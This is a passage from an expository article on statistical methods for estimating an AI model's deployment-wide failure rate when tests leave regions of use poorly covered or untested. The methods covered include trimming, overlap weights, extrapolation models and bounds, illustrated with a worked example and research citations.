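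*Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), an earlier and longer version of the 2009 paper, proposed choosing the cut-off that makes the estimate most precise. Dropping people shrinks the sample, which raises the variance, but dropping those for whom the effect is hardest to estimate also lowers it, sometimes by more. Suppose half the participants in a study are men and half of the men are treated. If fewer than about 9% of the women are treated, the estimate for men alone is more precise than the estimate for everyone, even though it uses only half the sample.

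The rule excludes any kind of input whose contribution to the variance is more than twice the average among the inputs that remain. For a failure rate, the contribution is the importance weight multiplied by the variance of the test result. If that variance is the same in every region, only the weights matter. The average weight across regions A and B is 0.91, so the limit is about 1.8, and region C is far above it. The rule drops C and D, which leaves an estimated failure rate of 0.19% for A and B.

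Test results are not equally variable, however, and using their actual variances makes the selection worse. A pass/fail result with failure rate r has variance r(1 − r), which is close to r when r is small. With the observed rates, the rule would also drop region B and leave only ordinary chat, with a failure rate of 0.1% and a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. It would select chat largely because chat is the safest region. Crump and colleagues recommend assuming equal variances, partly so that nobody looks at the outcomes before choosing the sample, and that precaution is essential in a safety evaluation.

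Quantile trimming fixes the proportion to drop instead of the cut-off. Lu and Basu did this when they chose to keep 90% of their target population. The estimand is the average over the best-covered 90%, or whatever proportion the analyst chose, and which inputs that includes depends on the data. *Causal Effect Estimation after Propensity Score Trimming with Continuous Treatments* (2023) compares the two approaches in a simulation where the treatment is a dose. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 removed about half of the subjects at the most extreme doses and almost none at moderate ones. Dropping a fixed proportion at every dose removed fewer subjects at the extremes, but it left in some people with very small scores, who could still destabilise the estimate. Similarly, in the running example, a developer who dropped the worst-covered 1% of use would remove a third of region D and keep the other two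 thirds, which would still have no tests.

### Overlap weights and weight truncation

Any cut-off treats two nearly identical inputs differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky propose a gradual alternative, overlap weights, which weight each unit by its probability of belonging to the opposite group. A test's weight is therefore the probability that an input of its kind came from deployment. With equal numbers of tests and deployment records, the weights are 0.47 in region A, 0.50 in B and 0.88 in C. A test in region C then counts about twice as much as one in region A, compared with eight times as much under importance weighting. The estimated failure rate is about 0.22%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

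These weights can't exceed 1, and if outcomes are equally variable they give the smallest variance of any weights in a broad class. The estimand is the failure rate in a population that is 77% region A, 21% region B and 2% region C, which matches neither the deployment mix nor the test mix. In medicine, there is a good argument for caring about such a population. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, describe it as the patients for whom there is clinical equipoise, meaning that doctors are unsure which treatment is better. A trial would enrol those patients. In AI evaluation, the overlap population consists of inputs that developers happened to test about as often as users send them, and there is no particular reason to care about those.

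The overlap population also changes with the size of the pool. The same test results give a rate of 0.20% with ten times as many deployment records as tests and 0.27% with a tenth as many, so a developer could lower the reported rate just by downloading more usage logs.

Weight truncation keeps every test but caps the large weights. If the developer caps weights at 3, region C's weight falls from 7.07 to 3, and the self-normalised estimate is 0.25%. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the target of truncation as the overall population, the same as for uncapped weights. The target is nominally unchanged because truncation excludes no tested inputs, but the cap makes region C count for about 3% of use instead of 7%, which biases the estimate towards the failure rates of the other regions. Truncation does not help with region D, which has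 no tests to weight.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | What the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop D | 0.32% | 0.15 | 97% of use: regions A, B and C |
| Drop C and D | 0.19% | 0.06 | 90% of use: regions A and B |
| Overlap weights | 0.22% | 0.07 | a mix of 77% A, 21% B and 2% C |
| Weights capped at 3 | 0.25% | 0.09 | all use in name, but C counts for 3% and D for nothing |

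All four estimates come from the same 5,050 tests of the same model. Matsouaka and Zhou object that arbitrary thresholds allow cherry-picking. A developer who computed all four estimates could report one 40% lower than the first without misreporting any test. The obvious way to guard against this is to fix the trimming rule before grading the tests.

### How far off a trimmed rate can be

The earlier formula for the error from ignoring untested inputs also applies when the evaluator drops regions that do have tests. If s is the share of use that the evaluator omits, O the failure rate in that share and R the failure rate in the rest, the error from presenting R as the deployment-wide rate is:

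overall rate − R = s × (O − R)

Suppose that region D's true failure rate is 5% and the observed rates elsewhere are correct. The deployment-wide rate is then 0.31 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.46%, higher than every estimate in the table. A developer who dropped only D would report 0.32%, which is 0.03 × (5 − 0.32) = 0.14 points too low. If the developer dropped C as well, the omitted 10% of use would have a failure rate of 2.9%, and the reported rate of 0.19% would be 0.10 × (2.9 − 0.19) = 0.27 points too low.

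We can also solve the formula for the failure rate the omitted inputs would need for the true rate to be double the reported one. For the 0.32% estimate, region D would have to fail about 11% of the time. For the 0.19% estimate, regions C and D together would have to fail only 2.1% of the time, and region C's observed rate is already 2%. So the more precise estimate is also much more likely to be far from the deployment-wide rate.

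Trimming understates risk whenever the model fails more often on the omitted inputs than on the rest, and there are reasons to expect this in AI evaluation. Testers tend to skip inputs that are expensive to run or hard to grade. Long sessions are both, and they also give a model more chances to go wrong. Few testers may be able to grade a rare language, and the model probably saw less of that language in training. The frail patients missing from diabetes trials fit the same pattern. Trimming can also overstate risk. If a test suite consists mostly of deliberate attacks, the omitted inputs may be routine requests on which the model rarely fails.

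Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, simulated what this error does to confidence intervals. Each of 1,000 people had a single characteristic, a number between 0 and 1, and near the ends of that range almost everyone or almost no one was treated. Without trimming, the intervals were very wide but stayed around the true effect. To trim, they tried five cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.05 and kept whichever gave the shortest interval, which they describe as a standard heuristic. As they enlarged the poorly covered region, the trimmed intervals drifted away from the true effect, and the proportion that contained it fell sharply. The trimmed intervals were still short, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the intervals alone.

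The drift depends on how Ma, Huang and Namkoong set up the simulation. The treatment effect at the ends of the range is three times the average, so trimming removes the people who are least like everyone else. They found a similar failure using data from a real experiment on bonuses for unemployed people who found work, but there too they arranged for coverage to be poor among people with unusually large or small estimated effects. The simulations therefore show how trimming fails when gaps and unusual outcomes coincide. They can't show how often the two coincide in practice. (The paper's own remedy is to add a worst-case interval for the omitted part.)

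### When a narrower question is worth answering

Despite this, trimming has a good record of correctly answering the narrower question. Much of the evidence comes from economics, where researchers check estimates from observational data against randomised experiments. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews four decades of this work, starting with LaLonde's 1986 study of job training, and concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimation method. LaLonde's own regression and selection models did not need overlap because they assumed a particular mathematical form for the outcomes.

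In the job training data, an extreme case, Crump and colleagues' rule keeps only 312 of 2,675 people, because most of the comparison group had little in common with the trainees. They calculate that this reduces the variance by a factor of 160,000. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) used the variance-minimising rule, which removed 32% of the observational sample. Without trimming, all the estimators closed most of the gap between the naive comparison and the experimental result, but their estimates were still somewhat too high.

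These studies support trimming as a way to get accurate estimates for the retained group, but they provide little evidence about whether that group resembles everyone else. Trimming appeals to evaluators mainly for a similar reason. The 0.32% figure requires no prediction about long sessions, and the population it describes is easy to state.

Medical statisticians also argue that the people they exclude are often irrelevant to the question being studied. Matsouaka and Zhou give the example of a study of breastfeeding that includes women who cannot breastfeed for medical reasons. The effect of breastfeeding on their infants is irrelevant, since these women will never breastfeed. This argument fails for AI evaluation because users will start long sessions, and the model will respond, whether or not the developer tested such sessions.

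This is why the policy objection is stronger here than in medicine. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) point out that changing the estimand may make a study less useful to policymakers, because the estimate may not represent the population they care about. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release cares about all of its users. Crump and colleagues say it will usually be hard to argue that the retained group is of interest in itself, and they recommend reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the one for the full population. They also suggest that trimming is suited to testing whether a treatment harms at least some group. By the same logic, a trimmed rate can show that a model fails too often on some inputs, but not that it is safe overall.

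The retained population may also be hard to describe. Users can tell whether "sessions of up to 32 steps" includes their own inputs, but not whether "inputs with an estimated score above 0.1" does when the score comes from a classifier with hundreds of features. Trimming with such a classifier may also leave few inputs to report on. D'Amour and colleagues show that the proportion of units an analyst can keep depends on how well the best possible classifier separates the two groups, and they expect studies with many features to need trimming more often.

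Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky add that the retained group can vary from study to study. If one company reports a failure rate of 0.32% and another reports 0.19%, the second company's model might be safer, or that company might have dropped more of its users.

### Correcting for what trimming removed

Ideally, an evaluator could have the precision of trimming without changing the quantity being estimated. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for doubly robust estimators. It first shows that ordinary trimming removes these estimators' protection against a wrong outcome model. The weights can correct the outcome model's errors only where there are data, and trimming discards some of those data. In 10,000 simulated datasets with correct weights and a wrong outcome model, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 71% of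 the time with a trimming cut-off of 0.05 and 34% with a cut-off of 0.10.

The correction estimates what the discarded part would have contributed. In an evaluator's terms, let a be the probability that an input of some kind is tested. The weighted estimate takes the outcome model's errors on the tested inputs and divides them by a, which makes it unstable when a is close to zero. But as a shrinks, fewer of those inputs are tested, so the quantity being divided shrinks too, and the ratio approaches a finite limit. That limit is the outcome model's average error on the inputs that were barely tested. The method proceeds as follows:

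1. Drop the inputs for which a is below the cut-off (0.05 is the recommended value).
2. Fit a smooth curve to the relationship between a and the outcome model's errors, and use it to estimate the limit as a approaches zero.
3. Multiply the limit by the share of inputs below the cut-off, and add the result to the trimmed estimate.

In the same simulations, this brought the coverage of the intervals back to about 95%. The paper also applies the method to the effect of US retirement accounts on savings. Two of the 9,910 people had weights of about 31 and 98, and because of them the standard estimate was that taking part reduced a person's financial assets by $13,042. The corrected estimate was an increase of $8,864, in line with earlier research. Most of that change came from removing the influence of the two people, and little came from the correction itself.

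The correction works only for practical gaps. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues assume that every input has an above-zero probability of being tested and that outcomes change smoothly as that probability approaches zero. Liu and colleagues likewise say that several earlier methods, whose trimming bias disappears in large samples, are effective for random violations of positivity but not for structural ones.

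Suppose the developer had tested sessions of every length up to 32 steps, but fewer and fewer as they got longer. The correction might then recover the contribution of the 30-step sessions, but it can't recover that of region D. If the developer entered D into the formula with a probability of zero, the software might still return a number, but that number would depend on the assumption that the outcome model is as wrong about 128-step sessions as it is about the rarest sessions in the tests. Region C is a practical gap, but with 50 tests and one failure there is too little data to fit a curve.

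### Restricting deployment to match the tests

A developer can also make the trimmed rate apply to the whole deployment by changing the product. If the developer limits sessions to 32 steps, region D no longer occurs in deployment, and the rate for regions A, B and C becomes the deployment-wide rate, subject to the usual assumptions about the tests.

The rate may not be exactly 0.32%, because users adapt. If they give up on long tasks, the mix of the remaining sessions stays the same and so does the estimate. If they split each 128-step task into four sessions of 32 steps, every 100 original sessions become 109, of which 32 are in region B, and the estimate rises to 0.34%. This second estimate assumes that a session continuing a half-finished task fails no more often than any other session in region B, which the developer would need to test.

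The restriction also has to be enforced. A step limit is easy to enforce in software, and a few sessions getting past it would have little effect on the failure rate. If one long session in ten got past the limit, those sessions would make up about 0.3% of use. Even if they all failed, the rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, compared with 3 points if there were no limit.

Restricting region C would be harder to do and harder to justify. To make 0.19% the deployment-wide rate, the developer would also have to refuse requests in the rarely tested languages. That requires a classifier, which will make mistakes, especially when users switch languages halfway through. It would also block 7% of the product's use to avoid running a few hundred more tests. For languages, more testing is clearly the better option. For very long sessions, where the developer would first have to build new test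 software, a temporary limit is more reasonable, provided the developer withdraws the 0.32% figure when it lifts the limit.

### Stating the restriction

Without such a limit, the developer needs to state what the trimmed rate leaves out. They could write, "We estimate that 0.32% of sessions of up to 32 steps end in failure. These sessions make up 97% of expected use. We did not test longer sessions, and this figure does not apply to them." Readers then know which uses are missing and how common they are, and can put their own guess for the missing rate into the error formula. In a real example from a developer, Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the traffic they did not exclude.

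The sentence "The deployment-wide failure rate is 0.32%, excluding sessions with insufficient data" mentions an exclusion, but the reader can't tell that the excluded sessions are the longest ones. "In typical use, the failure rate is 0.19%" is worse because it implies that speakers of less common languages are not typical users. A phrase like "with extreme weights truncated" is accurate, but few readers would realise that the truncation more than halves the influence of one group of users on the result.

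The wording matters most for region C, because leaving it out hides a failure in 50 tests, whereas region D was never tested. A developer who reports 0.19% should give the region C result next to it.

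## Extrapolating with a model into untested inputs

An evaluator who wants a rate for all of deployment, including region D (sessions of about 128 steps), can try to predict what the missing tests would have found. The prediction comes from an outcome model:

1. Fit a function m(x) that predicts the failure rate from features of the input, such as session length, using the inputs that have tests.
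2. Apply the function to every input in a sample of deployment records, including kinds of input that the tests never covered.
3. Average the predictions.

In the earlier notation, the estimate is the sum over all x of P(x) × m(x). The estimand is still the deployment-wide failure rate, so the evaluator doesn't have to explain which users the figure leaves out. But the evaluator has to assume that m(x) is right for untested inputs, where there are no results to check it against.

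Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, separate two assumptions. The first is that the function is correct over the range the data cover, which an evaluator can check. The second is that it remains correct beyond that range. A function can be exactly correct for every session of up to 32 steps and badly wrong at 128, and testing the shorter sessions would not reveal the error.

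### Three predictions for region D

Suppose that the developer splits the 1,000 tests in region B (tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps) by session length.

| Session length | Tests | Failures | Rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 600 | 1 | 0.17% |
| 16 steps | 300 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 32 steps | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

The simplest outcome model ignores length and predicts region B's average, 0.5%, for longer sessions too.

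In a second model, every step has the same chance h of causing a failure, so a session of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − h)^n. The tests contain five failures in 12,800 steps, so the estimate of h is about 0.039%. For a 128-step session, the model gives a failure rate of about 4.9%.

The third is a logistic curve in the logarithm of length. It multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor each time the length doubles. The fitted odds are about 0.0018 at 8 steps, and the factor is about 3.4. Going from 8 steps to 128 takes four doublings, so the odds become 0.0018 × 3.4⁴, or 0.24, which is a failure rate of about 19%. (With an unrounded factor it would be 20%. Small changes in the factor matter because the curve applies it four times.)

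| Outcome model | Failures it implies at 8, 16 and 32 steps | Predicted rate in D | 95% interval for D | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.2% | 0.33% |
| Constant risk per step | 1.9, 1.9, 1.2 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 11% | 0.46% |
| Logistic in log length | 1.1, 1.8, 2.1 | 19% | 0.9% to 88% | 0.89% |

The overall rates use the observed rates for regions A, B and C, which contribute 0.31 points. They also assume that deployed sessions in region B have the same mix of lengths as the tested ones. If the deployed sessions were longer, the second and third models would raise region B's contribution too.

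The highest overall rate is 2.7 times the lowest, and the test results are weak evidence for choosing between the models. There is some evidence against the flat rate, because if length made no difference, five failures would be this concentrated in the longer sessions only about 3% of the time. There is almost no evidence on whether the risk per step is constant or rising. The observed results are about 1.5 times as probable under the logistic curve as under constant risk, but the logistic curve has an extra parameter to fit them. Even so, its prediction for region D is four times the prediction under constant risk.

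A single test result could change which model predicts the higher failure rate for region D. If one of the two failures at 32 steps had happened at 8 steps instead, the logistic prediction would fall from 19% to about 3%, while the constant-risk prediction would stay at 4.9%.

The intervals don't solve this problem, because each one describes only the uncertainty that remains if its own model is correct. The flat-rate and constant-risk intervals each exclude the other two models' predictions. A developer who reported only the second row would give a range of 1.6% to 11%, while another reasonable curve predicted 19%. The logistic interval reflects more of the uncertainty, mainly because the model has to estimate a slope from five failures.

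Some models fall between the second and the third. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on how AI agents fail at longer tasks, treats success as getting through every part of a task in turn. In its model, the accumulated risk grows roughly as a power of task length, and a power of 1 means constant risk per step. Fitting the model to region B gives a power of about 1.8 and a predicted rate of about 22% for region D. The prediction therefore depends mostly on whether the risk per step rises as a session goes on, and less on the exact formula for the curve.

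### A real example of the same problem

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar comparison on real data (METR, 2026). It estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a human would need. Its standard method fits a logistic curve in log task length to results on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR tried eleven alternatives, including simple rolling averages and a Weibull curve, in which the accumulated risk of failure grows as a power of task length.

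For Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest AI model on this measure, reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the task length at 50% success and about 2 at 80% success. The estimates for most other AI models varied less. METR attributes this to Opus 4.6 being closest to the end of the task suite, where fewer data constrain the curve. Several of the curves predicted held-out tasks about equally well, so there was no way to choose between them from the data.

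In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the estimated task length for 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. An evaluator who extrapolates from short sessions to long ones has the same problem, because a grading mistake on an 8-step session can change the prediction at 128 steps.

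These differences are smaller than those in the invented example, partly because METR was estimating a point near the edge of its data and had far more successes and failures to fit. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. In January 2026, it had already cautioned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

### Why a good fit is not enough

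King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a general result about this. Take two outcome models that give about the same prediction at some point X* in the middle of the data, and suppose that neither can be steeper than some limit, L₁ for one and L₂ for the other. At any other point x, their predictions can differ by at most:

(L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to X*

The proof is short. Moving from X* to x, the first prediction can change by at most L₁ times the distance and the second by at most L₂ times the distance. In the worst case they move in opposite directions. The possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the data. This is a ceiling, so two models may still agree far away, but their agreement near the data is no reason to expect it. (Limits on steepness can also produce bounds on the failure rate itself, which the next section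 covers.)

King and Zeng conclude that choosing a model more carefully does not help with inputs far from the data. There is no evidence there for comparing candidate models, so the fact that a curve fits the observed data best is no reason to prefer it there. An analyst needs better data, better theory or a different question. In their example, a regression estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income. The same equation implies that 50 more years would add $50,000, and software will calculate that figure just as easily.

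They also propose measuring how far a question lies from the data before fitting a model. One of their measures divides the distance on each feature by that feature's range. For region D, the result depends on whether we count steps or doublings. The tests run from 8 to 32 steps, a range of 24, and region D is 96 steps beyond them, which is four times the tested range. In doublings, the tests span two and region D is two beyond them, so the distance equals the tested range. The logistic curve uses doublings, so by this measure it extrapolates a quarter as far as a straight line in steps.

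Critics proposed measures that rely more on modelling assumptions. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but say that researchers usually can't be certain of them. The developer can't be certain of its modelling assumptions in region D either.

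### Letting uncertainty grow with distance

Statisticians have developed methods that extrapolate and aim to report accurately how uncertain the result is. *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap* (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018) uses an ensemble of decision trees, which needs few assumptions, to estimate effects where treated and untreated people overlap. Trees extrapolate badly because they predict a constant beyond their last cut-off point. So the method fits a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, to the trees' estimates and extends that curve into the region without overlap.

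It also adds variance outside the overlap region. With a continuous outcome, the variance increases by the range of the estimated effects for every 0.1 that a person's propensity score lies outside that region. This formula is a convention that worked well in simulations, and it can't be confirmed from the data.

In simulations with correct propensity scores, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the true effect essentially every time. Intervals from the trees alone contained it 99% of the time when the region without overlap was small and 71% when it was large. With a wrong propensity model, coverage fell to between 35% and 62% for the combined method and to 12% or less for the trees alone. Nethery and colleagues suggest considering trimming or weighting instead when more than 15% of the data lacks overlap.

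Their real application shows that keeping the original estimand can make the estimate less certain. They studied whether US counties with natural gas compressor stations had larger increases in thyroid cancer mortality. About 12% of the counties lacked overlap. After trimming, the estimated effect was 1.09, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.04. For all counties, the estimate was similar, at 0.99, but the interval was wider and included zero (−0.31 to 2.24).

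Two features limit the method's use for region D. First, it assumes that gaps arose by chance in a finite sample, but region D is empty because the test software stops at 32 steps. Second, Nethery and colleagues leave out the extra variance for yes-or-no outcomes such as pass or fail, because their simulations suggested it was unnecessary, so an evaluator of AI failures would be working without the method's main safeguard.

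A Gaussian process avoids the sharp line between the two regions. It is a probability distribution over curves, in which a function called the kernel determines how closely the values at two inputs are related, given the distance between them. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, show how the uncertainty grows in a simple case with one informative observation at distance d:

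variance = η² × [1 − η² / (η² + σ²) × exp(−(d / l)²)]

Here η² is the variance before seeing any data, σ² is the noise variance of the observation, and l is the length scale, which controls how quickly the curve can change. As d increases, the last term shrinks towards zero and the variance rises towards η² but never exceeds it. The analyst's prior therefore determines the uncertainty far from the data.

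The length scale l matters a great deal for a region like D, which is two doublings from the longest test. Ignoring noise, a length scale of one doubling leaves 98% of the original variance at that distance, so the tests provide almost no information about D, while a length scale of four doublings leaves 22%. The evaluator would have to estimate l from five failures in sessions of at most 32 steps.

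Zhu and colleagues tried four kernels in two simulated settings and got similar results from each. This is reassuring for small gaps inside a mostly well-covered population, which they designed the method for, but not for a whole region beyond the data. In the simulations that had favoured the tree-and-spline method, the Gaussian process's intervals also contained the true value almost every time, and its posterior standard deviations were less than half as large in all three settings.

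It did much worse with many covariates. Coverage was 43% with 10 relevant covariates, 7% after Zhu and colleagues added 25 irrelevant ones, and 35% with 50 irrelevant ones. In the same tests, the tree-and-spline method's intervals covered the true value about half the time. Its coverage was 96% to 99% in Nethery and colleagues' own version of these simulations, so these figures evidently depend on details of the set-up. An evaluator should be wary of giving either method hundreds of text features.

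### Bringing in outside knowledge

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues take a different approach, which they call synthesis. They fit a statistical model where there are data and, where there are none, use a mathematical model built from other sources, such as laboratory studies or expert judgement. *Transportability without positivity* notes that physicists, engineers and climate scientists already combine the two kinds of model.

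They tested the idea on simulated HIV trials that enrolled only people with at most 300 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per cubic millimetre of blood, while the target population also included people with higher counts. When the trend in the trial continued unchanged above 300, ordinary extrapolation worked, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the trend bent above 300, extrapolation overestimated the effect by 22%, and its intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. The intervals from synthesis contained it about 95% of the time.

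Halving the number of trial participants raised coverage for extrapolation from 7% to 25%, because the larger sample had produced narrower intervals around the wrong answer.

The comparison favours synthesis because the outside information came from simulated people drawn from the target population itself. A harder version replaced that information with a wide range of possible bends centred on zero. The estimate was then as biased as ordinary extrapolation, but the intervals were about 2.6 times as wide and contained the truth 95% of the time. This supports one of Zivich and colleagues' main arguments, that extrapolating from a fitted curve is the same as using a mathematical model that assumes, with complete certainty, that the fitted pattern continues unchanged beyond the data. An analyst who rejects synthesis because outside knowledge is weak therefore has no better grounds for plain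 extrapolation.

A real application combined a trial of 276 women with a cohort of 1,932 women with HIV, of whom 71% had CD4 counts within the trial's range. Extrapolation estimated that two drugs raised the count by 51 cells more than one drug did, with an interval from −47 to 150. Synthesis used earlier drug studies to set limits on the effect outside the trial's range, and gave a range of 50 to 94 cells, or 23 to 120 after allowing for sampling error. This is narrower than the extrapolation interval because the limits ruled out large harmful effects in advance, so a reader who disagrees with the limits should also reject the result.

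An AI developer might have comparable knowledge. Suppose that records from an earlier AI model include many long sessions, and that its risk per step was one to three times as high after step 32 as before. Applying that ratio to the new model's risk per step of 0.039% gives a rate of 4.9% to 12% for region D and an overall rate of 0.46% to 0.66%. This estimate assumes that the ratio carries over from one AI model to the next, but people can at least use evidence to debate that assumption.

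METR's comparison gives some support for pooling data from several AI models to estimate a slope. Logistic curves with one slope shared by all the models predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model. But those slopes describe success at tasks, and slopes for harmful behaviour might vary more between models.

Flexible software can't replace such knowledge. In *Comparing the Performance of Estimators for Transporting Trial Treatment Effects*, a simulation study presented at the ISPOR Europe health economics conference in November 2026, Tai and Lin compared seven estimators. They fitted the models with an ensemble of machine-learning methods. When outcomes followed a linear trend, the outcome-model and doubly robust estimators had little bias, even with a structural gap. When the trend was non-linear in the gap, all seven estimators were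 substantially biased, under both near and complete violations of positivity. Normalising the weights reduced the variance slightly but did not reduce the bias. The abstract doesn't give the size of the biases. Tai and Lin conclude that the results support synthesis.

### Limiting negative weights

Extrapolation can also hide inside ordinary regression. Many estimators are weighted averages of the observed outcomes, and when the target lies beyond the data, some of the weights have to be negative. If the developer fits a straight line in log length to region B's 1,000 test results, the prediction for 128 steps is:

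1.27 × (rate at 32 steps) + 1.47 × (rate at 16 steps) − 1.73 × (rate at 8 steps) = 3.2%

Because the 8-step sessions have a negative weight, one more failure among them would lower the predicted failure rate for 128-step sessions from 3.2% to 2.9%. This makes sense only if the linear model is right, since a higher starting point then means a shallower slope.

Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, add a penalty on negative weights. With no penalty, their estimator behaves like linear regression. With a very large one, all weights are positive and the estimate can't go outside the range of the observed outcomes. In between, it trades off errors from a mismatch between the weighted data and the target, a wrong outcome model, and noise. They recommend trying the whole range of penalties and reporting how the estimate changes, along with the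 share of the total weight that is negative. In the example above, that share is 39%.

Arbour and colleagues ran a small simulation with ten data points and a target outside them. Any penalty increased the error when the true outcome was linear, but a moderate penalty did best when it was curved. They then applied the method to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, focusing on Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines, a group with few participants. As the penalty increased, the estimated difference between the treatments moved towards zero and in some cases changed sign. They advise interpreting the estimates for this group with caution and repeat an earlier recommendation to collect more representative trial data.

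For region D, if noise is ignored, the heaviest penalty puts all the weight on the 32-step sessions and predicts 2%, so the predictions run from 2% to 3.2% and the overall rate from 0.37% to 0.41%. These ranges are narrow, but varying the penalty can't show the developer whether the true curve bends upwards, as the logistic curve does, because every estimate comes from a straight line or something flatter.

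### Short steps and jumps

Extrapolation is easiest to defend when the untested inputs are only slightly beyond the tested range on a measured scale. If region D consisted of 40-step sessions instead of 128-step ones, the three original models would predict failure rates of 0.5%, 1.6% and 3% there, giving overall rates of 0.33%, 0.36% and 0.40%. The developer still wouldn't know which model was right, but the difference would hardly matter for most decisions. The developer can also test the method by setting aside the 32-step results and predicting them from the shorter sessions, a check described in a later section.

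Even over a short distance, extrapolation requires the mechanism behind failures to stay the same. Suppose that the product starts to summarise earlier steps once a session passes 64 steps, to save memory. A summary might drop the user's instruction not to delete files. That cause of failure doesn't exist at 32 steps, so a curve fitted to the shorter sessions can't predict it. King and Zeng's result assumes that predictions change gradually, but a change in the software can produce a sudden jump. Before extrapolating, the developer should look for such thresholds between the tested range and the target.

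A new language is harder, because languages have no natural order along which to continue a trend. If an outcome model has a separate term for each tested language, it has no term for a new one. Depending on the settings, the software might stop with an error or treat the new language as the reference language, often English, without warning. A better approach is to replace the name of the language with something measurable, such as how much of the AI model's training data was in that language. If failure rates fall steadily with training data across 20 tested languages, it is reasonable to predict the rate for a similar 21st. Another approach is to treat the new language as a random draw from the same population as the tested ones, so that the spread in their failure rates gives the uncertainty. This approach fails if developers tested the easiest languages first.

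New tools can create kinds of failure that could not have occurred in the tests. An AI model without access to email can't email a confidential file to the wrong person, however many sessions the developer runs. The failure rate in those sessions may still be some evidence of how careful the model is in general, but using it to estimate a failure rate for email requires a theory of what the two situations share. Even with such a theory, extrapolating to new attacks is doubtful, because attackers choose attacks that can get past whatever the tests covered.

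### Users and attackers who adapt

All of these calculations treat the failure rates and the shares of use as fixed. Attackers break this assumption by choosing inputs according to how often the AI model fails on them, which makes P(x) depend on r(x).

Suppose that attackers account for one in 1,000 uses, all within ordinary chat, and that their first attempts succeed 0.1% of the time, the same as region A's failure rate. They then contribute 0.0001 percentage points to the overall rate. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of finding a prompt that works. If that prompt works every time and the attackers all switch to it, their contribution rises to 0.1 percentage points, more than all of ordinary chat contributes in the original table. The region's failure rate rises because the mix of prompts has changed, even though the AI model is the same and may be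 no more likely than before to respond harmfully to any given prompt.

An outcome model fitted to the attackers' early attempts would miss this, even with plenty of data. Testers can imitate the search to learn how much effort a successful attack takes. To turn that into a deployment-wide rate, the developer would also have to predict how many people will make the effort, how widely they will share what they find, and how quickly the developer will block it, which can bring the rate back down.

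Ordinary users adapt too. If a new AI model is better at long tasks, people will probably give it more of them. Suppose region D grows from 3% to 10% of use and the other regions shrink in proportion. The overall failure rates under the three outcome models become 0.34%, 0.78% and 2.2%. The choice of outcome model also matters more, because the untested region now has more than three times the weight. The developer can handle this shift more easily than an attack, by recalculating the average under several forecasts of usage. The shift may be small over short periods. In the forecasts by Williams and colleagues described earlier, changes in what users asked caused less error than differences between the test and real environments.

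### What refusing to extrapolate assumes

Most ways of avoiding a prediction for region D still assume a failure rate for it. Reporting 0.31% as the overall rate assumes that long sessions never fail, and reporting 0.32% assumes that they fail as often as everything else. Both assumptions are less plausible than the constant-risk model, and neither appears in the calculation, where a reader could question it.

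Zivich and colleagues make the same point about medical trials, writing that "abstaining from a decision is a decision". Restricting the analysis to the people a trial covered is valid for those people, but doctors still have to treat everyone else. The restricted analysis gives them no guidance for those patients, so they may withhold a drug that would have helped or prescribe one that does harm.

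The argument counts against a developer who leaves region D out of the estimate and then releases the product for long sessions, but not against one who says the rate is unknown and limits sessions to 32 steps until tests exist. It also doesn't justify choosing one curve and reporting 0.46% as if it had been measured. With only five failures, the developer can defend reporting 0.33%, 0.46% and 0.89% together, each with the assumption behind it. The true rate could still lie outside that range, because the three estimates come only from the models that someone thought to try.

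## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and a wider interval

The failure rate in region D (sessions of about 128 steps) must be between 0% and 100%, which limits the deployment-wide rate even without any tests of that region. In the running example, regions A, B and C contribute 0.31 percentage points. If no session in region D fails, the overall rate is 0.31%. If every session there fails, D adds 3 percentage points, its whole share of use, and the overall rate is 3.31%. Ignoring sampling error, the true rate must lie between these two values.

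Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and use the term partial identification for the general approach of reporting a range. The range is as wide as the uncovered share of use, here 3 percentage points. Another million tests in regions A, B and C would locate the two ends more precisely but not bring them closer together.

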